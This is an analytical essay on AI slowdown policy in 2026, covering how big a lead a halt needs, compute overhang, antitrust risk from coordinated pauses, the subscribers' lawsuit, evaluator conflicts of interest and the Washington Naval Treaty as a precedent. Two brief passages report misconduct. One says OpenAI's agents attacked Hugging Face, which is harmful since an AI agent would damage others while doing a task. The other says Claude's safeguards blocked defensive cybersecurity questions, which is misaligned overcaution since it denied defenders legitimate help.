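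The leader's total delay can't exceed its lead if it is to stay ahead, so a gentler slowdown can last longer but doesn't add more delay. In the earlier model, a rival at full speed erased a seven-month lead in seven months if the leader stopped and in 28 months if the leader ran at three-quarters speed, but both set the leader back seven months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because China learns from American models and methods.

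Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. One year might just fit within that estimate, but two would not. To get two, the United States would have to lengthen its lead first, which Amodei also wants, or persuade China to slow down too.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks even two years would be too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably international coordination. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He names Plan S, drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI Futures Project's own Plan A as possible agreements. Under Plan A, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the two countries would pause frontier research together for a couple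 of years. The American lead would no longer limit how long the halt could last, because China would be bound as well.

If the negotiations failed, Lifland would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. But the pause would have used up part of the US lead, leaving less room for a slow restart. In the sequel that Lifland discusses, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

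The lead-sized limit is hard to apply because nobody knows the size of the lead. 80,000 Hours reports that Sacks has put it at six to nine months, and ChinaTalk estimates about nine. If a government stopped development for nine months when its real lead was four, and China kept its full speed, that government would end up five months behind. A four-month pause would avoid that, but if the lead were really nine months, it would give up five months that could have gone into safety. Alexander reports that supporters of a surgical pause recommend being very conservative about both the length of the lead and when dangerous AI will arrive. According to the summary of *ModelTalk*, a podcast with Schneider, Lambert and Sun, Nathan Lambert raised a more basic objection, that nobody can measure the frontier.

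A country can also use its lead only once, and people have proposed different uses for it. Parrack would use some of it to improve security. Fist and colleagues want a longer lead so that the United States has more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. A surgical pause requires the lead to be intact just before dangerous AI arrives, so any months of it used in 2026 would not be available later.

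Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but they are confident that it should start by roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* likewise recommends using slowdown time in "critical windows", when extra safety work is most useful. It warns that people may not recognize when they are in one, and that staying there without doing useful work raises the risk that someone steals the model.

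Poor security is the best argument for using some of the lead now. If American companies race ahead and China steals their best model, they will lose the months they saved. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

People who value the lead for its own sake would find any halt too long. Sacks said that because the United States was only months ahead, "every month counts". Qian infers from American policy that the preferred lead over China is "the larger, the better". On that view, the United States could not spare any time for a halt even if its lead doubled.

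### Restarting after a halt

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume from a worse position. The leader's position at the restart depends partly on who has accumulated the most chips.

Compute overhang is the stock of chips that developers cannot use for training during a halt. Capabilities can jump when the halt ends and developers start training on those chips. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that a pause on training might slow the search for better algorithms a little but would not slow improvements in hardware. After six months, companies would rush to train models on all the hardware they had accumulated. Alexander considers one large jump more dangerous than gradual progress, which lets researchers find faults in weaker models first.

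The jump would favour whoever had the most chips. Suppose that during a year without training the American laboratory went from 3.5 units of compute to 7, while the Chinese laboratory went from 1 to 1.2. By the square-root rule, the American laboratory would have been 1.87 times as fast as the Chinese one before the halt and would be 2.42 times as fast after it. China could therefore catch up during the halt and fall behind again afterwards.

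An absolute cap has a similar effect. Under the cap of one unit, all three developers do research equally fast, but the leader has another 2.5 units it can switch to research on the day the cap ends. Followers would therefore want governments to raise the cap slowly. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the debate Alexander summarised, expected a pause to end abruptly, because political pressure would make a gradual end difficult as countries outside the pause began to catch up.

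Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the chips would mostly serve customers until the rule ended, when companies could return them to research. Companies might also generate training data before a halt and store it for use afterwards, which would favour those with the most spare compute. A ban on making training-capable chips would leave a smaller overhang than a ban on training, because new inference-only chips would be of little use for training the next model.

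In an agreement between states, an overhang gives each side a reason to break the deal first. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder". It considers this a smaller problem for a domestic slowdown, which would be shorter. For an international agreement, it proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the other cheated.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that this would be easy. A delay of even a few days could be fatal, and a country planning to cheat might secretly disable its chips' shutdown mechanisms and send troops to guard its data centres. A third power that could also advance quickly, such as Europe, would complicate the arrangement. The country with the most chips would gain the most from a sudden restart, so an agreement that left America with more chips could worry China even if neither country was training anything.

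### Calls made just after a release

The calls to slow down in September 2026 came within days of major releases. 9to5Mac reported Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and AFP reported on 3 September that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra. In *Pacing consensus*, a blog post of 6 September, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Amodei published his essay six days later.

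OpenAI's timing is open to sharper criticism. According to 80,000 Hours, the people testing Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A critic could reasonably ask why the slowdown should start with the next model rather than with Astra.

How much a halt favors a company that has just released a model depends on the halt's design. Suppose two companies each release a model every six months, the first in early September and the second in early December. A six-month ban on releases from mid-September would delay the first company's next model by about two weeks and the second company's by more than three months. The first company would also have a newer product to sell in the meantime. A limit on research compute would give the first company much less of an advantage, since both companies do research all year.

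Amodei did not propose a freeze on releases. Companies also release models so often that almost any call for a slowdown will come soon after a release. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of the caller's purpose.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also calls the essay's timing "impeccable", but mainly for other reasons. Public concern had risen after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the summer's hacks had made the danger easier to believe. Alberto mentions the theory that the essay was marketing ahead of a stock-market flotation, but takes Amodei's worries at face value.

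If a halt restricted releases, governments could announce the start date several months ahead to reduce the advantage of having released a model just before the halt. But companies might then rush to release unfinished models before the deadline.

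## Choosing who is bound

A law that binds every AI developer can provoke the lock-in accusation, because it favours large companies that can spread the cost over more sales. Exempting small companies can provoke the catch-up accusation, because they can work at full speed while the leaders wait. The leading companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but American subscribers have already sued four of them for allegedly doing that.

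### Costs that weigh most on small companies

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a dominant company can profit from a cost it also has to pay. If the cost hurts its rivals more, they sell less or charge more, and the dominant company can raise its own price. It gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit. Unlike a price war, this strategy requires no period of losses, and it can work even if no rival goes bankrupt.

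Suppose safety audits cost every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 40 percent for one with $50 million. If weaker competition let the large company raise its prices by 0.1 percent without losing customers, it would recover the cost of the audits. A 1 percent rise would bring in $200 million, ten times their cost.

Real audits could cost much more. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The table compares the two amounts.

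| Annual revenue | Burden at $20 million a year | Burden at $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 400% |
| $500 million | 4% | 40% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

A small developer would presumably need fewer evaluators than Anthropic, so its burden would be smaller than the last column shows. But some of the work, such as building secure access for outsiders, costs about the same whatever the developer's size.

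Salop and Scheffman's argument applies less well to the leading AI companies than it first appears. A company gains by handicapping the rivals that hold its prices down. Google and OpenAI limit what Anthropic can charge, but both can easily afford a $20 million audit requirement. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has little effect on Anthropic's prices. The requirement would therefore do little to protect Anthropic from its closest competitors, though it might stop a start-up from becoming one.

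Waiting for approval can also hurt a small company more than a large one. Suppose a government can examine two models a month and the established companies submit ten at once. A start-up that applies next would wait until the sixth month. The established companies could sell their older models in the meantime, while a start-up with no product on the market would have to pay its staff out of savings. In an extreme case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years, according to a column by Erick Erickson in Townhall.

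The American government's procedure is far milder. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) describes a 2 June executive order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release.

Erickson's column, which he says Anthropic's model Claude wrote with only a few edits from him, argues that product liability is better than audits because liability grows with the harm a product can do. That would spare small companies the fixed cost of audits. However, a start-up with $50 million could not pay for the damage from a billion-dollar cyberattack, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it less reason to be careful than it gives a large company. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but small companies might struggle to afford the premiums.

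There is good evidence that a broad regulation can concentrate a market. The EU began enforcing its data-protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Much of the increase came from the growing share of vendors owned by Google and Facebook. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the law's effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

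Something similar could happen in AI if a bank that worried about breaking a new AI law chose a large supplier over a start-up, as the websites did. But the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so the study is little evidence of how a law that exempts them would work. It also measured how many websites used each vendor, not prices or profits. Recovery might be slower in AI too, because a website can add a new analytics vendor in days, whereas a developer that has fallen behind may need many months to train a competitive model.

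### Size thresholds

The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers. Illinois' SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The start-up in the example would then pay nothing, but a company just above the threshold would still pay 4 percent of its revenue for a $20 million audit, 40 times the share paid by a company with $20 billion in revenue. The last million dollars of revenue that took a company over the threshold would also trigger the full $20 million bill. Fees that rose with revenue would avoid this sudden increase.

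Erickson argues that if approval depended on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. If he means a threshold above which developers need approval, this is backwards, because start-ups with small models could continue without it. His complaint makes sense for a start-up that wants to train a large model but cannot afford the approval process. A size threshold therefore protects companies that stay small better than those trying to grow.

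An exemption for small companies also doesn't stop the large ones from forming a cartel. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan with one by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric during the Great Depression, who wanted trade associations to coordinate companies with at least 50 employees. The magazine says Swope's plan inspired much of the National Recovery Administration, the US agency that organised industry-wide codes in the 1930s.

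Whether a threshold helps laggards catch up depends on what the law requires. SB 53's reporting duties take little time away from research, so exempting a start-up from them would hardly help it catch up. An exemption from a halt with the same threshold would help much more. If the leaders worked at three-quarters speed for a year, an exempt company at full speed would gain three months on them.

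Most small companies lack the compute to take advantage of this. The exceptions are companies with a lot of capital and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would exempt such a company no matter how powerful its models became.

A training-compute threshold would cover it, but a government would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bind smaller companies, renewing the complaint about lock-in.

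A threshold based on dangerous capabilities avoids some of this, since a start-up's model would be exempt only while it was too weak to be dangerous. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and if every developer has to pay for the tests, each again faces a fixed cost. A government could solve this by providing the first round of tests free.

A US threshold can restrict only what a Chinese laboratory sells or releases in the United States, not its research in China. A size exemption may therefore answer much of the lock-in accusation as it applies to companies, but leave the catch-up accusation as it applies to states unaddressed.

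### Open-weight developers

Open weights are a separate case because nobody can recall them after release. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can switch the model off, but users who have downloaded an open one can keep running it and remove its safeguards. A rule that required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would amount to a ban on open weights, even if it never mentioned them.

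Exempting open weights from a halt would give laggards an easy way to catch up. If an American company published a model's weights, a Chinese laboratory would have the model itself the same day, without having to distil it. The exemption would also attract closed developers, which could escape the halt by promising to publish their next model.

A ban would have the opposite effect, removing some of closed developers' cheapest competition. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the real target of Amodei's proposals, although his essay does not mention them. Erickson thinks Meta's open models would suffer most. He writes that they trail the best closed models by about four months, and that this gap "closes on its own unless Washington keeps it open". Epoch's lower estimate for open-weight models in general is also four months, but it does not show that the gap closes by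 itself.

If the United States banned open releases, American developers of open models would lose the most. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and users abroad could still download them, so Anthropic and OpenAI would still face their strongest open competitors in much of the world.

Open models also help people defend against attacks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not use Claude to study the attack because Claude's safeguards restrict questions about cybersecurity, according to The American Conservative. The company used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

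The EU's AI Act offers a compromise by exempting open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A similar rule for a halt would exempt developers of weaker open models but bind those at the frontier. Open models could still warrant stricter testing before release, since their developers cannot correct a mistake afterwards. This testing need not slow the developers' research.

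### When a joint slowdown is a cartel

Companies usually form a cartel to raise prices, but they can also agree to improve their products more slowly. Suppose two AI companies each spend $15 billion a year on training, mostly because each fears falling behind the other. Neither can safely cut its spending alone, but if both cut to $10 billion, each saves $5 billion without falling behind, while their customers wait longer for better models. The American Conservative argues that this is why pacing appeals to companies that are still losing money.

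Competition authorities have punished agreements of this kind even when they did not involve prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do better. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

Cartels often break down because members cheat in secret. The American Conservative argues that published railway rates once solved this problem for the railway companies, because a member could no longer offer customers a hidden discount. It says Amodei's plan to let outsiders verify what each company is doing would serve the same purpose. The comparison is fair because a safety agreement and a cartel both depend on members being able to trust each other. Verification would make either kind of agreement last longer,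 so we cannot tell from it which kind the companies have made.

American law on this question rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, explains that courts treat nakedly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without weighing any benefits. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which compares the benefits for competition with the harm. The analysis calls a coordinated pause a hard case. A plaintiff would describe it as a plain agreement to stop competing, while the companies could answer that buyers benefit from safer products.

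The companies could not simply argue that competition is too dangerous. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe work. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. An AI company would have a better chance if it could show that a specific, temporary restraint made a specific product safer.

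This problem came up before Amodei's September essay. In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. Their lawyers want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) dates the filing to 18 September, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report from the next day, also says they filed that Friday.

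The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him. They say the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs trace the discussions back several months and cite the employees' July statement. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous".

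They accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement. Four executives publicly approving of the same idea is weaker evidence than a promise to delay particular models. Altman's clearest commitment on 12 September was to admit evaluators. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence. The plaintiffs could present that as a willingness to coordinate without permission, and OpenAI as a decision to act alone.

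The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Anthropic's delays in the autumn make this easier than it was in September, when no company had named a model it would delay. But a delay that Anthropic chose on its own would not be illegal, and a subscriber would have to estimate how much better Claude would have been without the delay.

Another lawsuit shows that American courts take alleged agreements to slow production seriously. According to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*, a federal judge in New Mexico let the core of a case proceed against oil companies accused of conspiring to raise prices by slowing shale oil production. At that stage a judge decides only whether the accusations, if true, would support a legal claim. The harm from a higher oil price is also easier to measure than the harm from a chatbot that improves more slowly.

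The AI case has so far produced a dispute over procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs asked the judge on 27 October to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied the request to separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the case with the other three companies but does not settle whether any of them broke the law.

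### Legal ways to slow down

Sacks answers that each company should slow down alone, without asking for antitrust relief. He is right about the law, because Section 1 covers only agreements, and the plaintiffs concede this. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI independently decided to follow, neither would need an exemption. But no company wants to go first, and asking rivals for assurance that they will follow begins to look like an agreement.

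Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI examined several alternatives in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the others pause related work once notified. The developers then analyse the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

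In the loosest version, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk but gives the least assurance. Developers could instead promise each other to pause, but a court would be most likely to treat this arrangement as an illegal agreement. Or they could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if it found a dangerous model at any of them. They might not need to speak to each other, but a court could still find that they had agreed through the auditor. The antitrust problem is smallest if a law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising, and single out antitrust law as an obstacle developers would have to overcome.

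The scheme would also draw accusations of lock-in from laggards that had to pause because of a danger found in the leader's model, and accusations of catch-up if it let them continue.

Asking the government for a law is the safest legal route. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), large coal companies had allegedly agreed with the miners' union on wages that smaller, less mechanised mines could not afford, an early example of raising rivals' costs. They had also allegedly lobbied officials for a minimum wage that would hurt the small mines. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law allows companies to lobby public officials jointly, even if they intend to eliminate competition. Antitrust law can still stop companies from agreeing privately to lock out rivals.

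A law also binds companies that do not want to slow down. For this reason, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing" in a passage that The American Conservative quotes. The antitrust waiver he requested is much narrower and would cover "certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies could use it to compare test results or discuss standards, but it might not protect a promise to delay a model.

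Other routes would protect joint safety work. *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) examines the *ancillary restraints* doctrine, which lets rivals limit competition if the limit is reasonably necessary to a useful joint project. For example, two companies testing each other's unreleased models might agree not to release them until the tests were finished. A general promise to do less research would be harder to defend because it would not be part of any joint project.

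The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, wants authorities to judge cooperation on safety tests and standards under the rule of reason, with safe harbours where appropriate. It cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research. However, the Act would be little help with a halt, because it generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research unless the restriction protects confidential information.

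American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have been considering replacements. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) urged them to keep the main themes of the old guidelines and clarify the doctrine of ancillary restraints. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) said that uncertainty may already limit safety work, citing a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. Clearer guidelines would help with such tests, but they would not prevent private lawsuits like the one the subscribers brought.

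### Who inspects the companies

Even under an otherwise fair rule, an evaluator could favour one company by overlooking its violations or being stricter with its rivals. The evaluator would also see unreleased models at several companies, so a leak could help a company that is behind catch up. Sacks wrote that METR, the organisation Amodei gave as an example, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (Townhall reprints the post).

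The American Conservative makes the most specific version of this charge, saying that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, provides some of METR's money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine does not say how much METR received from Open Philanthropy or when.

Erickson's column points out that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and fund groups that work on AI safety. The column wrongly says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Erickson does not show that either man has influenced METR's findings.

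METR describes itself as a non-profit that relies on donations. It says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it announced about $17 million in funding from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by the conference organiser TED.

METR has answered the charge that Anthropic pays it, but Sacks alleged something slightly different. METR's policy on company payments would still let it take money from a foundation whose donors own shares in Anthropic. The personal connections are also real, but they run through a funder and do not show that Anthropic controls METR. METR could reduce the suspicion by publishing each donor's share of its budget and any stake that its large donors hold in AI companies.

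Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it. An evaluator that expects $200 million a year from the company it inspects has a reason not to upset that company. Replacing METR with a commercial firm would remove METR's conflict but introduce this one.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely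 to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A government could use the same method for AI by collecting fees from developers and assigning the evaluators itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a frontier model and many of their staff have worked at the companies they would inspect. Repeating an evaluation is also harder than measuring smoke twice, since experts can disagree about whether the same results show that a model is dangerous. But fees in proportion to revenue would reduce the burden on small companies, and neither Anthropic nor its rivals could choose their own inspector.

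## How earlier arms freezes treated leaders and laggards

Governments accused one another of lock-in and catch-up over the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the halt to nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, and the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. The naval treaty lasted until the end of 1936 and the test halt lasted just under three years, but the freeze never took effect.

### A ratio for battleships

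In 1921 Britain had the most battleships afloat, the United States was building the most new ones, and Japan was third. According to the U.S. Navy, a plan President Woodrow Wilson proposed in 1919 would have taken the American fleet past Britain's.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 with a speech printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). He wanted the naval powers to abandon the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) they were building, scrap some older ones and start no more for at least ten years. The United States would give up 15 new ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million. The American, British and Japanese fleets would then stay in a 5:5:3 ratio by tonnage.

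Japan's navy saw the ratio as a lock-in. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji wanted a fleet at least 70 percent as strong as America's. When his government accepted 60 percent, he swore that "war with America starts today!", according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Some Americans, however, thought the treaty favoured Japan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints a critic's charge that the Japanese had arrived with a concealed plan and used the quarrel over the ratio as "a cloud of dust" to hide it.

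Hughes denied that he had chosen the ratio to hold Japan back. In a telegram to the ambassador in Tokyo, published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that he had measured each navy's existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships. By that measure, Japan had closer to 50 percent of American strength than 60, and he had offered 60 "to be very liberal". A half-built ship counted as half a ship, according to a press report from the time held by the National Library of New Zealand.

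The treaty looks even more favorable to Japan and Britain when measured against a different baseline. If each country had finished the capital ships it was already building and scrapped its old ones as planned, the Japanese fleet would have been about half the size of the American one and the British fleet about two-thirds. This rough calculation, based on the tonnages in the American plan and the treaty, leaves out eight ships that Japan had planned but not begun. It also assumes that Congress would have kept paying, although Senator William Borah was already trying to cut the money for battleships.

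Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, seems to have reasoned similarly. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw that limits could help Japan because the American fleet would have to shrink too. A laggard that expects to fall further behind can gain from a ratio that officially makes it inferior. China could be in that position with AI if the American advantage in chips is going to grow.

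In return for Japan's acceptance of 60 percent, the three powers also agreed, at Kato's request, not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. An American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would therefore have had no strong base in the western Pacific, and a smaller Japanese fleet would have had a better chance of beating it. The limits did not apply to Hawaii, or to Singapore, which lay west of the boundary and where Britain went on to build a large base.

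Amodei's proposal for AI offers China no such compensation. Its controls on chips and distillation would be like asking Japan to accept 60 percent while the United States fortified Guam. Offering to ease some chip controls would be closer to the 1922 bargain, but it would give up part of the advantage that makes Americans willing to slow down.

### Exceptions for three countries' ships

The American plan would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship. Japanese newspapers objected that the navy had already commissioned it, so it did not belong on a list of unfinished ships. The ship was also very popular in Japan, and Kato pleaded to keep it.

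Hughes and Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, agreed on condition that the others received something too. According to a newspaper report from the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Balfour insisted that the ratio stay unchanged and that Japan scrap an older ship to make up for the *Mutsu*. The United States then finished two more battleships, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones despite the ten-year break. Balfour argued that Britain's newest ship, the *Hood*, dated from before the Battle of Jutland in 1916 and only partly reflected its lessons.

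The table shows the result, with tonnages from the *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). "Newest ships" are those the treaty counts as post-Jutland.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest ships in the original American plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newest ships after the exceptions | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total tonnage after the exceptions | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
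| Limit on tonnage as new ships replaced old ones | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Ships planned for 1942 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

Japan kept the *Mutsu* but lost its equality in the newest ships. Until replacements could bring the fleets into line, its fleet was also 57 percent as large as America's instead of 60 percent. The exception for Japan, the laggard, had led to exceptions for both leaders that together were worth more than the *Mutsu*.

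France and Italy had older fleets, so they were allowed to start new battleships in 1927, 1929 and 1931 while the three larger navies waited. France still disliked the process. Hughes had proposed to deal with France and Italy after the leading three had agreed. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records the French worry that the others might settle a principle in France's absence that would count against it later. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship. European or Indian developers might object in much the same way to compute limits that Washington and Beijing had negotiated without them.

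A baseline that includes unfinished work also gives everyone a reason to start more projects. Navy General Board, a naval history website, argues that Britain formally ordered four huge battlecruisers a few weeks before the conference only to bargain with them, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. Britain then listed all four among the ships it was giving up. If governments based AI limits on the data centres that companies had built or planned, companies would probably announce many more. Counting only chips installed by an earlier date would make the baseline harder to inflate.

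### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits in the ratio 5:5:3 for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the negotiators dropped them. According to New Zealand's official report on the conference, Britain wanted to abolish submarines, which had nearly starved it in the war. When the others refused, Britain would not limit the ships it needed to fight submarines. It said it had needed an average of at least 3,000 anti-submarine craft to deal with the nine or ten German submarines operating near its coasts at any one time.

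The Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies then competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. Over the next five years Britain laid down nearly twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. American admirals wanted 10,000-ton cruisers too, but Congress authorised only eight and at first funded two. The powers tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed.

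According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted a compromise in London in 1930 that gave it little more than 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers and almost 70 percent in smaller ships and cruisers together. The United States also agreed not to finish its last heavy cruiser until 1938. Japan would therefore have 72.2 percent in 1935, when the powers were due to negotiate again, before its share fell to the final ratio, which had not changed. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the London agreement also extended the break in battleship building through 1936.

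The leader therefore lost some of its lead partly because it built less than the rules allowed. An AI halt could have the same result if the rules allowed American companies a generous amount of safety-tested research but investors or Congress would not fund it, while Chinese developers used their whole allowance.

The treaty did not limit aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial ones and the Americans thought it impractical to restrict them. New Zealand's delegate wrote with regret that the treaty held back the battleship but left aircraft, its most formidable future enemy, free to develop. The treaty did limit aircraft carriers, but it let each power convert into carriers two ships it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

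AI developers would have many ways to do what the cruiser builders did and shift their effort to whatever was still allowed. If a halt limited pretraining, they could spend more on reinforcement learning. If it limited both, they could look for better algorithms or give existing models more time to reason about each problem. The advantage would go to whoever was best at the unrestricted activity. That might not be the present leader, although a leader with more chips would have an advantage in any activity that used a lot of them. Chips used to serve customers also pose the same problem as commercial aircraft, because companies can quickly switch many of them to research.

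### Japan leaves the treaty

Resentment of the ratio grew in Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had needed the Emperor's help to get the London treaty approved, and a gunman shot him six weeks later. Hamaguchi died of his injuries the following year. Kato Kanji's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit" for all three navies. *No Ratios*, in Papers Past, reports that Saito Hirosi, Japan's ambassador in Washington, called the ratio system inappropriate in a speech. According to another Papers Past report, he offered to discard half the Japanese navy if the others accepted equality. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied that the United States stood for equal security, not equal armaments. The United States and Britain argued that equal fleets would leave them weaker than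 Japan in the Pacific because they had two or more oceans to defend.

A common upper limit is an absolute cap, and a ratio has the same effect on relative strength as a proportional cut. As the earlier comparison of compute limits would suggest, the laggard wanted the absolute cap and the leaders wanted to keep the ratio. They disagreed about whether fairness meant equal fleets or equal safety.

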